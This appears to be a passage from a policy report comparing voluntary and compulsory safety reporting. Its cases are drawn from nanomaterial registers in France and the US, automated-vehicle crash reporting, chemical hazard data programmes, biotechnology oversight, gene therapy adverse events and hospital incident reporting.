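The reports were poor. ANSES, the French food, environmental and occupational health agency that manages the register, reviewed the 52,000 reports submitted between 2013 and 2017. The agency's *Nanomaterials* (2020) found that 90% of the characterisation data, the measurements that distinguish one nanomaterial from another, such as particle size, surface area and surface charge, were unusable. Only 10% of the reports described the material's use correctly.

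### Why the French data were poor

This is partly because companies could leave out information that the law required. A ministerial order of 2012 made most of the fields on the form compulsory, but when the register opened, the ministry let companies answer that the information was not available if they gave a reason. According to ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2025), a company could leave out much of a substance's physical description this way, and could also omit quantities and uses.

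The website checked whether a company had filled in each field, and later rejected impossible values such as negative numbers, but nobody routinely checked whether plausible values were true. The ministry ran one inspection campaign, which covered only industrial sites that French law already classed as environmentally hazardous.

Mistakes also spread from supplier to customer. A distributor can enter its supplier's declaration number instead of describing the material, and the website copies the supplier's data into the distributor's declaration. The distributor sees the chemical name but none of the measurements, so it cannot correct them. In 2025, 92% of declarations drew on a supplier's number. If a manufacturer enters the wrong particle size and 40 distributors cite its number, one company's error produces 41 faulty declarations. The figure of 90% may therefore exaggerate how many companies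 were careless. Some suppliers at the top of these chains are foreign companies with no duty to report, which file to help their French customers and may leave fields blank.

ANSES also criticised the exemptions and confidentiality rules. In 2008 the government had promised compulsory declaration of nanoparticles in consumer products, but the final decree exempted businesses that sell directly to the public. This reduced coverage but did not affect the accuracy of the reports submitted. The confidentiality rules automatically cover everything except a material's chemical name and its uses, so most outside researchers who might have noticed errors have never seen the measurements.

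In January 2022 the ministry tightened the form. Manufacturers and importers can no longer answer "information not available" in many of the fields that describe the substance, and importers cannot excuse missing information by saying that a supplier did not provide it. The ministry also removed "not applicable" from most of the lists of uses. The ministry had made no further changes by January 2026, when *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* reported that judging the effect on quality would require several years of filings.

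Early evidence comes from the 2025 filings. Of the French declarations, 96% included a standard chemical identification number, so companies can report accurately what they can look up. But when they had to choose the type of article the material would end up in, they picked "other" 86% of the time and typed in their own description. A company that sells a powder to a paint maker may not know what article the powder will end up in. After the ministry abolished "not applicable", "other" was the obvious substitute, and a risk assessor learns little more from it than from a blank.

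The register also contains no toxicity studies, because nobody has asked for them. The 2010 law allows the government to demand whatever companies know about a material's hazards and people's exposure to it. In February 2025 the Ministère de l'Écologie acknowledged that it had never used this power, and it still had not done so a year later. The French record therefore does not show whether companies are hiding bad results. Other public bodies have found the register useful for narrower purposes, such as studying builders' exposure to titanium dioxide.

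### Ninety notifications in America

The American rule of 2017 did cover hazard data. Companies must report on nanoscale forms of chemicals already on the US register, including any existing information about effects on health and the environment. They have to report only what they know or can reasonably find out, and EPA does not require any testing. A company reports once for each form of a material. It must report a new form at least 135 days before making it or, if it decides to make it fewer than 135 days ahead, within 30 days of the decision.

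By mid-2025, EPA had received 90 notifications, only one of them in the previous year (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*). Most concerned metals or metal oxides.

EPA seems to have expected many more. It estimated that industry would spend about 360,000 hours complying in the first year. If each report took 154 hours, as the agency had earlier estimated for the voluntary scheme, those hours would cover about 2,300 reports. EPA probably expected fewer than that, since companies would also spend time reading the rule and working out whether it applied to them, but it is very unlikely to have expected as few as 90.

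The exemptions explain at least some of the difference. The text of the rule, in the eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*, the government's online code of regulations, excuses:

- companies whose annual sales, together with their parent company's, are below $11 million;
- companies that have already filed a legal notice for the same form of the substance since the start of 2005;
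- any information that a company had already given to the voluntary scheme, unless it now makes a different form;
- materials that a company did not make at the nanoscale for the sake of some new property.

General exemptions also cover small quantities that a company makes only for research. The exemption for low sales matters especially in this industry, because regulators may know least about start-ups that make a single unusual nanomaterial.

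The 90 notifications under the compulsory rule and the 123 materials in the voluntary scheme are largely counts of different things, so the lower number does not show that compulsory reporting did worse. The voluntary scheme included many research materials, which the new rule would not normally cover, and carbon nanotubes mostly come to EPA through the separate process for new chemicals. Companies also did not have to resend information they had volunteered, so a successful voluntary scheme would have reduced the compulsory total.

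The 90 notifications could therefore cover nearly all eligible materials or only a small share of them. Without a count of the companies still subject to the rule after exemptions, no one can calculate uptake or coverage. The rule shows that a government can require reporting and still learn little about the market, but its results are weak evidence that companies broke the law.

### Why a filing before sale is harder to omit

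Bergeson and Hutton report that EPA has received almost 300 pre-market notices for nanoscale materials since January 2005. Companies file these notices for chemicals not yet on the US register, such as carbon nanotubes and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). EPA has received about 15 a year, so these notices are not numerous either. Their advantage is that a company that fails to file faces consequences.

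A company that ignores a request about a material it already sells can go on selling it, and loses nothing unless somebody discovers the omission. A company that must file a pre-market notice cannot lawfully begin production until EPA finishes its review, so it has a reason to file and to answer the agency's questions quickly. If it skips the notice, every later batch is unlawful, and a customer, competitor or customs officer who checks the register may notice that the chemical is missing.

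The timing also changes who is affected when data are missing. Under the voluntary scheme, a company without a toxicity study could sell as before, and the gap was EPA's problem. Under compulsory reporting, EPA still had little evidence about the hazards of many of these materials when it reviewed them, but it could allow production only under conditions. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists the usual ones: protective equipment for workers, limits on releases and uses, and sometimes mandatory testing. A manufacturer that wants to sell its nanotubes for more purposes then has a commercial reason to produce the evidence.

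Companies can still miss a pre-market filing, as several makers of nanotubes or fullerenes did. Large companies make the same mistake with ordinary chemicals. Hewlett-Packard, for example, paid $112,750 for failing to submit a notice and agreed to audit its other sites, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. The audit found further violations of chemical law, for which the company paid another $600,000, the most the settlement allowed.

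### Automated vehicles before and after 2021

American regulators tried both voluntary and compulsory reporting for automated driving. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited companies to publish "voluntary safety self-assessments". It suggested 12 topics, including how a vehicle detects objects, what it does when its systems fail and how the company tests it. Companies did not need NHTSA's approval and faced no penalty if they published nothing.

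On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. Uber's automated driving division had no formal safety plan at the time, and it first published a self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

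When the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, 16 companies had published assessments. The Department of Transportation had counted more than 80 companies testing automated vehicles, so uptake was at most about 20%. Some assessments explained a company's testing in detail, while others resembled marketing brochures. They rarely included figures for comparing safety between companies. The NTSB criticised NHTSA for neither requiring the assessments nor evaluating them, and recommended that it do both.

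In June 2021, NHTSA instead ordered about a hundred named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision, was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and faced fines of more than $20,000 a day if they did not. NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered roughly ten months of reporting and listed 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 involving driver assistance.

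Officials had never had such a record before, and it came from companies that previously did not have to report their crashes. But NHTSA itself pointed out several faults in the figures. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, partly because its cars transmit data automatically. A manufacturer whose cars don't transmit data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. More than one company may report the same crash. Companies do not have to say how far their vehicles have driven, so nobody can turn the counts into crash rates. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold their crash descriptions as confidential business information.

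In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It stopped and then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, the most important fact. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a criminal case, a further $500,000 for submitting a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting some reports months late. Video, police records and journalists made it possible to catch omissions like these, but an unreported toxicity study involves no visible accident for outsiders to investigate.

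NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Fewer reports after that date would not by themselves show that the vehicles had become safer.

The comparison between the two schemes is also imperfect, because NHTSA changed what it asked companies to report when it made reporting compulsory. Companies had previously been asked to explain why a vehicle should be safe, which takes more time and judgement than filling in a form about a crash. Compulsory reporting produced a list of crashes, but the NTSB had wanted companies to provide evidence about safety before a vehicle hit anyone.

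### The amnesty for old chemical studies

The chemical industry provides the clearest evidence that companies may break a duty to report hazards. Since 1977, American law has required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In February 1991 the agency offered a one-time amnesty to companies that searched their files for studies they should already have sent.

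According to EPA (1991), companies had told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for unreported studies. The maximum fine at the time was $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a study that was 100 days late could in theory cost $2.5 million. A company that audited its files and submitted 50 old studies would have been reporting itself for 50 violations. EPA was unlikely to find out about the studies if the company never looked for them.

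The amnesty replaced this open-ended risk with fixed penalties. A company registered and signed a standard contract, EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program*. It paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in people and $6,000 for most others, up to $1 million in total. Roughly 120 companies took part and submitted more than 10,000 studies.

Some of these studies may not have met the legal test of substantial risk. A company paying $6,000 per study reached the ceiling after 167 studies, and could then add any number of doubtful ones at no extra cost to protect itself against later prosecution. Companies had also complained about EPA's enforcement policy, although the agency insisted that it had interpreted the law consistently. But even if only one study in ten had clearly needed reporting, companies had failed to report about 1,000 such studies during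 the 14 years that the law had required them to.

Companies had studies of these chemicals but had not sent them, so missing data do not explain the lack of reporting. The amnesty does not show that nanomaterial companies were hiding studies too, because it drew on decades of testing by large manufacturers, whereas many nanomaterial companies were small and had tested little.

The amnesty also gives some support to those who stress a scheme's design, since EPA obtained the studies by reducing the penalty for coming forward. But like the waiver for pilots, it depended on the fear of a larger penalty, so a purely voluntary scheme can't offer anything similar.

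### Effects on uptake

A legal duty to report probably does raise uptake, and the strongest evidence comes from France. More than 1,000 organisations there were filing compulsory declarations every year, while EpiNano, a voluntary programme to monitor the health of people who handled nanomaterials, had trouble recruiting workplaces. The public health agency abandoned EpiNano in its existing form. *Report on the EpiNano National Program* (Chami, Delabre and colleagues, 2025) attributes the trouble partly to the lack of regulatory incentives or compulsory tools. It also mentions logistical problems, and taking part in EpiNano involved much more than filing a form, so the legal duty does not account for all of the difference.

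How much a duty to report helps depends on whether the regulator can tell who has failed to report. NHTSA named the companies that had to report, and members of the public can see a crash. EPA cannot see which studies a company holds, and although the law had required companies to report them since the 1970s, they did not hand them over until the agency reduced the penalties for coming forward. Exemptions can also remove much of the benefit of a duty, as the 90 American notifications suggest.

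### Effects on data quality

The case for compulsory reporting is much weaker when it comes to the quality of reports. A company can satisfy most reporting duties by submitting something, and if nobody checks it, an empty answer costs the company less than a careful one. The French companies that reported unusable measurements had obeyed the law as the ministry applied it.

The questions regulators ask matter at least as much as whether answering is compulsory. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, already required companies to register many of the substances that the French register covers, but until 2020 it had no specific requirements for nanomaterials. When ANSES examined the European registrations, it found very few mentions of nanomaterials, although companies had declared more than 300 chemical categories of them in France. REACH also applies only from one tonne a year, and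 72% of the French declarations of manufactured or imported quantities in 2025 were for less than that.

Better checks could correct some of these faults fairly cheaply. Because so many French distributors copy their suppliers' data, inspectors could improve thousands of declarations by examining the few at the top of each supply chain, as ANSES has suggested. But inspectors can't correct measurements that no company has made. The French register and the American rule of 2017 both collect, at most, what companies already know about hazards. To get new toxicity data, a government has to pay for the tests, order companies to do them, or restrict a product until someone does them.

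## Whether market and legal pressure make voluntary disclosure work

A company can face pressure to disclose even when no law requires it to. Customers may refuse a product that no official has reviewed, courts may ask whether the company took its industry's usual precautions, and politicians may threaten a stricter law. If this pressure works as well as a legal duty, governments could avoid years of rule-making. The United States has relied on such pressure several times for biotechnology and once for common industrial chemicals.

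### Rules for universities but not for companies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium could spread disease. In 1974 a committee chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. A meeting of 150 people from 15 countries, held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, recommended that most of the work go ahead with precautions.

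The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) explains that the guidelines set two kinds of precaution for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary hospital laboratory practices to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

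An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding, even if someone else had paid for the experiment. Private companies without NIH grants did not face this penalty, and the guidelines did not mention them.

Congress looked likely to close this gap. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to explore every way of making all researchers follow the guidelines. A committee of federal agencies recommended a new law in 1977, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* describes one proposal that would have made researchers register each project, publicly or privately funded, before starting it.

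Innovators worried about disclosing their research. Whale (1977) warned in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* that competitors could learn their secrets from licence applications, registered research plans and government inspections. Every drug company that the trade magazine C&EN contacted said it was already following the recombinant DNA guidelines voluntarily. A clipping of the C&EN article is preserved with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977). In the letter, Fornell, a patent administrator, asks for news of the legislation "so that we can do our lobbying bit".

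None of the 16 bills reached the floor of either chamber. Talbot reports great disagreement over their provisions. The scientific case for a law was also weakening. In June 1977 experts at a workshop agreed that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978. A few places, including New York State, Maryland and Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed their own laws, which required some companies to follow the guidelines.

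### What companies registered, and what they kept back

NIH did not give companies a formal way to take part until January 1980, about two years after the threat of legislation had faded. In May 1979, its advisory committee on recombinant DNA had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support compulsory compliance for institutions NIH did not fund. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, chose a voluntary scheme instead.

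Under this scheme, a company could register experiments, ask what the guidelines meant, or ask NIH to certify a new type of bacterium for use. It could also tell NIH who sat on its biosafety committee, the internal body that oversaw its experiments, and NIH would check that the committee met the guidelines. A company that wanted to grow more than 10 litres of altered bacteria could ask NIH to approve its plans.

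By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Talbot does not say how many companies were working with recombinant DNA, so the share that registered is unknown. Companies also submitted plans to produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon on a large scale, and NIH approved them.

*Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes problems caused by the strong secrecy that NIH's scheme offered companies. An official checked in advance whether the law would let the government keep a company's information confidential. A company that disagreed with the answer could withhold the information, even if NIH's advisers needed it. The advisory committee discussed trade secrets in closed sessions. Members who objected to closed sessions stayed away, so the committee reviewed companies' plans without their expertise.

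Officials had made allowances for company secrecy from early on. In the papers of Fredrickson, then director of NIH, a speaker points out that the federal committee's proposed national registry had an exception to protect companies' "proprietary interests". A government offer of faster patents had a similar exception. According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, an inventor could get a patent up to six months sooner by certifying compliance with the NIH guidelines, but could leave out any part that would make the inventor lose patent rights if followed.

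Checks on companies were also weak. The advisory committee began reviewing industrial plans in September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. From late 1980, each company's own biosafety committee decided whether its factory met the required standard. NIH's advisers could visit, but only to gather information, and NIH could not penalise a company that broke the guidelines. Patricia King, a lawyer on the advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee seemed to be approving projects it had no power to control.

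The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless thought companies had good reasons to comply. If someone sued over an accident, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Congress could also consider a law again. The precautions were fairly cheap for drug companies, which already had to keep their products free of contamination. Compliance became cheaper still in January 1980, when NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with the laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

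Market and legal pressure give companies more reason to take precautions than to report them. A company could defend itself in court by showing that it had followed the guidelines, whether or not it had told NIH. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines, but NIH was poorly placed to detect violations. The office also worried about companies that would enter the field later, because they would not have been around when legislation seemed inevitable.

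### Why developers of modified foods consult the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had much more success in getting companies to come forward. In 1992 it decided that most genetically modified crops were essentially the same as ordinary ones and so did not need its approval before sale. It invited developers to consult it anyway. A consultation works as follows:

1. The developer discusses with FDA how to establish that the new crop is essentially the same as the conventional one.
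2. It assesses the crop's safety and sends FDA a summary of the results.
3. FDA staff review the summary, ask for more information if they want it, and write a memo.
4. FDA sends the developer a letter saying that it has no further questions and that the developer remains responsible for the food's safety.

FDA completed 53 of these consultations between 1994 and 2001, according to Gurian-Sherman's *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net* (2003), a study for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* says developers "routinely participate" before they sell food from a new genetically engineered plant. That suggests much higher uptake than in the voluntary nanomaterial schemes in Britain and America. But FDA does not give a percentage, and its files would not include developers that never contacted it.

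Several kinds of pressure could explain this. A developer can show the letter to anyone who doubts the product. Grain traders have reason to want one because grain from many farms ends up in the same silo, and a single unreviewed variety could spoil a whole shipment. StarLink, a corn variety approved only for animal feed and other non-food uses, got into food this way. Foreign buyers could also add pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Biotechnology in the United States* describes calls for Congress to defend the country's competitive position in exporting these foods.

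The law also adds pressure, even though it does not require a consultation. If a crop may be harmful, FDA can demand full approval, as it would for a food additive. A developer that skips the consultation risks FDA raising this possibility after farmers have planted the crop. If the food hurt someone, the developer would have to explain to a court why it skipped a review that its competitors accepted.

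Crop developers also lose little by consulting FDA, and much less than companies lost by reporting unknown nanomaterials, because crop developers often have to deal with another regulator anyway. EPA must approve the pesticides that some crops are engineered to produce. In seven of the 14 files that Gurian-Sherman studied, the main added gene fell under EPA's authority, so the government would have known about those crops even if the developer had not gone to FDA.

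### What critics found in the files

Gurian-Sherman, who had reviewed the safety of engineered plants for EPA, examined 14 of the 53 files. He chose them to cover a range of crops, genes, companies and years, and to compare similar products. They were not a random sample, so his percentages may not hold for all 53.

In six of the 14 files, FDA had asked for more information. In three of those six, the developer did not supply what it wanted:

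- FDA asked about the composition of the green parts of a Monsanto corn variety, MON 809, which cattle might eat. Monsanto had no such data.
- FDA told the developer of another insect-resistant corn that nutritional data on the green parts would be "helpful". The developer sent little more than the protein content and argued that any nutritional change would also have affected how the plant grew.
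- FDA suggested that the developer of a third corn variety add the highest and lowest measurements for each nutrient. The developer replied that this would not significantly improve the evidence.

The FDA could not compel any of them. In Monsanto's case, it responded by limiting its letter to the grain and gave no assurance about the green parts. This was a mild sanction, but it put the company at some disadvantage for the missing data.

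Gurian-Sherman also found what he considered obvious errors that FDA had missed in three files. Two of the files were for a tomato and a cantaloupe with a gene from a virus that infects bacteria. Their developer argued that people were already exposed to the gene's protein in drinking water and in their own intestines, but none of the papers it cited mentioned the virus or the protein in either place. The third file, for a soybean, had an omission rather than an error, because the developer supplied no nutritional data on the plant as cattle feed. The omission was perhaps minor, since experts told Gurian-Sherman that farmers grew less than 1% of soybean acreage for this purpose.

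Developers of the same crop often measured different things. One of three tomato developers tested for all three natural toxins that Gurian-Sherman considered important, while the other two tested for only one. Two of four corn submissions included measurements of phytate, which makes it harder for the body to absorb minerals, and only one included measurements of another such substance. Some submissions were hundreds of pages long and others were 10 or 20.

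His most technical criticism concerns allergies. Many food allergens resist digestion, so developers mix a new protein with pepsin, a stomach enzyme, and see how quickly it breaks down. Using more pepsin makes the protein more likely to break down quickly and pass the test. One developer's later papers reported using 800 parts of pepsin to one part of one new protein, and 1,650 to one for another, whereas international guidance from 2001 recommended about 6.5 to one. The developer ran its tests before that guidance existed, but researchers had already published tests that used far less pepsin. FDA could not judge the method at the time because the summaries did not give the ratio.

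These findings concern the quality of the evidence, not harm. Gurian-Sherman thought the modified crops then on sale appeared safe to eat, and most of the data that developers refused to supply concerned animal feed. He also wanted compulsory approval and chose many of the criteria himself. But the documents support his main point that a developer could refuse FDA's request for data and still complete the consultation. Pressure from buyers does little to prevent this if they want the letter but never read the file behind it.

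Part of the problem was that a developer that wanted to submit better data would not always have known which data to collect. Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy*, found that the FDA wrote its 1992 policy when scientists knew little about how genetic engineering might change a food's composition. The agency could not identify methods for producers to screen for unintended toxins and allergens.

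FDA accepted some of the criticism of its reviews. *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, had examined the same programme a year before Gurian-Sherman did. It recommended that FDA's memos explain how thoroughly staff had evaluated each food and whether the company's tests were adequate. FDA later made the memos more detailed, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

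### The rule that FDA did not finish

In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it before selling a genetically modified food. The rule was still unfinished in July 2008, when the GAO reported that the agency considered voluntary notice sufficient. The FDA still describes the programme as voluntary.

If nearly all developers already consult FDA, making consultation compulsory would add few participants. Gurian-Sherman thought the proposed rule would guarantee that FDA saw every crop and give the public access to the data summaries, but he did not expect it to change FDA's evaluations. He wanted FDA to have the power to demand whatever data it needed.

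FDA says the same voluntary programme is also open to foods from gene-edited crops, whose developers alter a plant's own DNA, often without adding a gene from another species. But its statement about routine participation refers to genetically engineered plants, and developers of edited crops may face weaker pressures. A small edit can look exactly like a natural mutation, so a buyer may have no test that reveals it. Without such a test, a developer that skips the consultation has less reason to fear that a customer will find out.

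### Unreported harm in gene therapy trials

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, died in September 1999. His death seemed to be a direct result of the treatment, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* (2000). Gene therapy puts new genes into a patient's body, so it came under the NIH guidelines that had followed Asilomar. The guidelines required researchers to report serious adverse events, such as deaths and severe illnesses, to NIH immediately.

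After Gelsinger's death, NIH pressed researchers to submit anything they had not reported, and many late reports arrived. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* gives a total of 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen, which leaves 39 (5.6%) that it had. Distillations, a history of science magazine, also says that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 cases in the seven years before the death, although it counts volunteers rather than events.

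The true capture rate may have been lower than 5.6%, because the total of 691 comes from the researchers' own late reports, not an independent audit of patients' records, and leaves out any events they still had not disclosed. NIH and FDA also planned to compare how many events each agency had received, according to the Pink Sheet's *NIH-FDA Gene Therapy Trial Adverse Event Reporting Study Under Way*. This comparison can find events that researchers reported to only one agency, but not those they reported to neither.

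The NIH guidelines required these reports as a condition of funding, which California Healthline describes less precisely as a requirement of federal law. A university that accepted NIH money agreed to follow the guidelines and could lose the money if it did not. This arrangement falls between a voluntary request and a general legal duty, and formally it put more pressure on researchers than any of the voluntary nanomaterial schemes put on companies. In practice the pressure was weak, because NIH had failed to notice hundreds of missing reports.

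The researchers knew that their patients had died or fallen ill, so missing data cannot explain the failure. Commercial secrecy explains some of it. According to Relias Media's *NIH*, NIH's advisory committee discussed adverse events in public, but some researchers and companies had begun marking their reports confidential, which prevented the committee from reviewing them. NIH responded by proposing clearer wording, so some researchers may also have been unsure what they had to report.

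After the publicity, the FDA suspended human research in January 2000 at the University of Pennsylvania institute that had run the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died. The university later paid the government $514,000, and in 2005 the lead researcher accepted five years of restrictions on his work with human subjects. Public anger did get researchers to report, but only after Gelsinger's death, too late to warn him.

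### The High Production Volume Challenge

The largest American experiment with voluntary safety data involved ordinary chemicals. In 1998 EPA found that 43% of the chemicals that companies made or imported in the greatest quantities had no public data on basic toxicity, and only 7% had a full set of basic data. That year the agency launched the High Production Volume Challenge, with the support of the main chemical and petroleum trade associations and the Environmental Defense Fund. It covered 2,782 chemicals of which companies had made or imported at least one million pounds a year.

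EPA asked companies to "sponsor" these chemicals. A sponsor first sent in summaries of existing studies, with a plan for filling any gaps. EPA and the public had 120 days to comment. The sponsor then ran any necessary tests and submitted a final set of data, all of which EPA would publish.

Companies had until 1 December 1999 to volunteer, and EPA threatened to require testing of any chemical still without a sponsor after that date, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* (1999). More than 190 companies signed up in the first round.

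EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reported that 401 companies and 103 consortia, groups of companies that shared the work, had joined by 2004. Consortia reduce the temptation to let a competitor pay for a study that benefits everyone. But companies did not deliver all the data they had promised. *High Hopes, Low Marks*, a review for the Environmental Defense Fund (Denison 2007), counted what had arrived by July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline for final data. At that point, 2,164 of the original chemicals were still eligible. Companies no longer made some of the others in large quantities, and foreign governments were dealing with another 193.

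| Stage reached by July 2007 | Chemicals | Share of eligible chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible | 2,164 | 100% |
| A company had agreed to sponsor it | 1,899 | 88% |
| First submission received | 1,515 | 70% |
| Final data received | 959 | 44% |

The threat of test rules and the publicity influenced companies most when they were deciding whether to sign up. EPA publicly credited sponsors when they made a commitment, and a company that made one also avoided the promised test rules. Companies that later missed a deadline faced very minor consequences. The sponsors of 31 chemicals had still not sent a first submission more than three and a half years after it was due.

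EPA contributed to the delays. Sponsors were supposed to wait for its comments before starting new tests, and by March 2005 it had reviewed only eight of the 61 submissions whose comment periods had closed.

### What the chemical companies already knew

The Challenge produced strong evidence that many companies had studied the hazards of their chemicals without publishing the results. Sponsors had submitted about 11,600 existing studies by 2004, and 59% of them (more than 6,800) had not been public when the programme began. Like the studies from EPA's 1991 amnesty, though, these concerned long-established chemicals, so they provide little information about nanomaterials.

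Sponsors did much less new testing, proposing new tests for fewer than 10% of the data items EPA wanted. They filled many of the remaining gaps with estimates, often by grouping similar chemicals and applying the results for one to the others. For example, a company that has tested two closely related solvents may reasonably predict the toxicity of a third. This saves money and spares laboratory animals, but the prediction is reliable only if the chemicals are similar enough.

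EPA or the Environmental Defense Fund disagreed with the justification for nearly half of the groups they reviewed. For 83% of the submissions they reviewed, at least one of the two said that more tests or information were or might be needed. The Fund's average grade for the submissions it reviewed fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. These figures describe first submissions, and sponsors may have corrected many of the faults later. The Fund was also a campaigning organisation that graded companies by its own standards.

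The Environmental Defense Fund, then called Environmental Defense, became more critical of the programme as the deadlines passed. In its *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (June 2004), Denison called the Challenge "incredibly successful" as a whole. Three years later he gave the chemical industry a D. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, maintained that the programme had closed the data gap and that complete data were available for more than 2,200 chemicals. Denison's count contradicts the second claim, and even a complete set of data would have supported only an initial screening, not a full risk assessment.

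### When the threat was weak

In 2007, 265 eligible chemicals still had no sponsor. EPA proposed a rule in December 2000 to require tests on 37 unsponsored chemicals, but did not finish it until March 2006. The final rule covered only 17, and EPA soon dropped one of those. In more than eight years, the agency had carried out its threat to require tests for 16 of the unsponsored chemicals, or 6%.

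The law made it difficult for EPA to order tests. EPA had to show that existing data were inadequate and that the tests were necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced a great deal of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. EPA often lacked this evidence, which was why it wanted the tests. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) reported that the Environmental Defense Fund and 15 other groups were still commenting in 2012 on a proposed rule for the final 45 unsponsored chemicals. Hundreds had never had a sponsor, but EPA was pursuing only those that companies still made in large quantities, according to the Environmental Defense Fund.

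Companies that signed up in 1999 could not have known how slowly EPA would act, though its record should have made them doubt that it would act quickly. In three decades it had obtained tests on only about 200 chemicals under this law. Fear of test rules was therefore probably not the only reason for the high uptake. Companies also received public credit, and joining was fairly cheap because they already had much of the data and could estimate more.

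A later programme for newer chemicals suggests that the threat and publicity did matter. After 1998, another 574 chemicals that were not covered by the Challenge or a related programme reached the one-million-pound level. In 2005 the industry's trade associations announced their own voluntary programme for them, with a deadline for volunteering that December. By July 2007 companies had agreed to sponsor 231 of these chemicals, or 40%, compared with 88% in the original Challenge. The newer programme had been running for less time, and sponsoring its chemicals may have cost more because fewer data on them were public. But it also lacked a government deadline backed by the prospect of compulsory tests.

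## Whether protected near-miss reporting captures events and leads to action

NASA receives more than 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, but nobody knows what share of events they cover. Federal auditors have measured the equivalent share in American hospitals. Hospital staff usually report to their employer rather than a neutral recipient, so the findings apply to ordinary incident reporting, not the full aviation design. American railways copied that design more closely. In 2015, Congress gave legal protection to companies that share information about cyber attacks. Even a scheme that receives plenty of reports can fail if nobody uses them, as a collision over Washington showed in January 2025.

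### Forty reports of 293 harmful events

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) looked for harm in patients' medical records, then looked for the matching reports. The office took a random sample of 780 people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records and passed 420 cases to physicians, who found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The least serious events caused temporary problems that needed treatment, and the most serious caused death.

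The office then asked the 195 hospitals involved whether their incident reporting systems contained each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them, or about 14% (with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 18%), according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The true rate may have been somewhat higher, because the office asked roughly two years after the events. Some hospitals may have lost their records by then, or hesitated to release them for fear of lawsuits.

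Staff did no better with the worst events, reporting only two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. Whether the harm happened at an obvious moment seems to have mattered more than how severe it was. Staff reported all five falls that injured patients, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Administrators worried that hospitals would put too much effort into preventing falls and too little into preventing slower harms, such as blood clots.

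### Why hospital staff did not report

The office asked hospitals to explain each missing report.

| Hospital's explanation | Share of all 293 events |
| --- | --- |
| Staff usually report this type of event but did not this time | 24.6% |
| Staff could see no error | 12.0% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 11.6% |
| The harm was slight, or staff had dealt with it | 10.6% |
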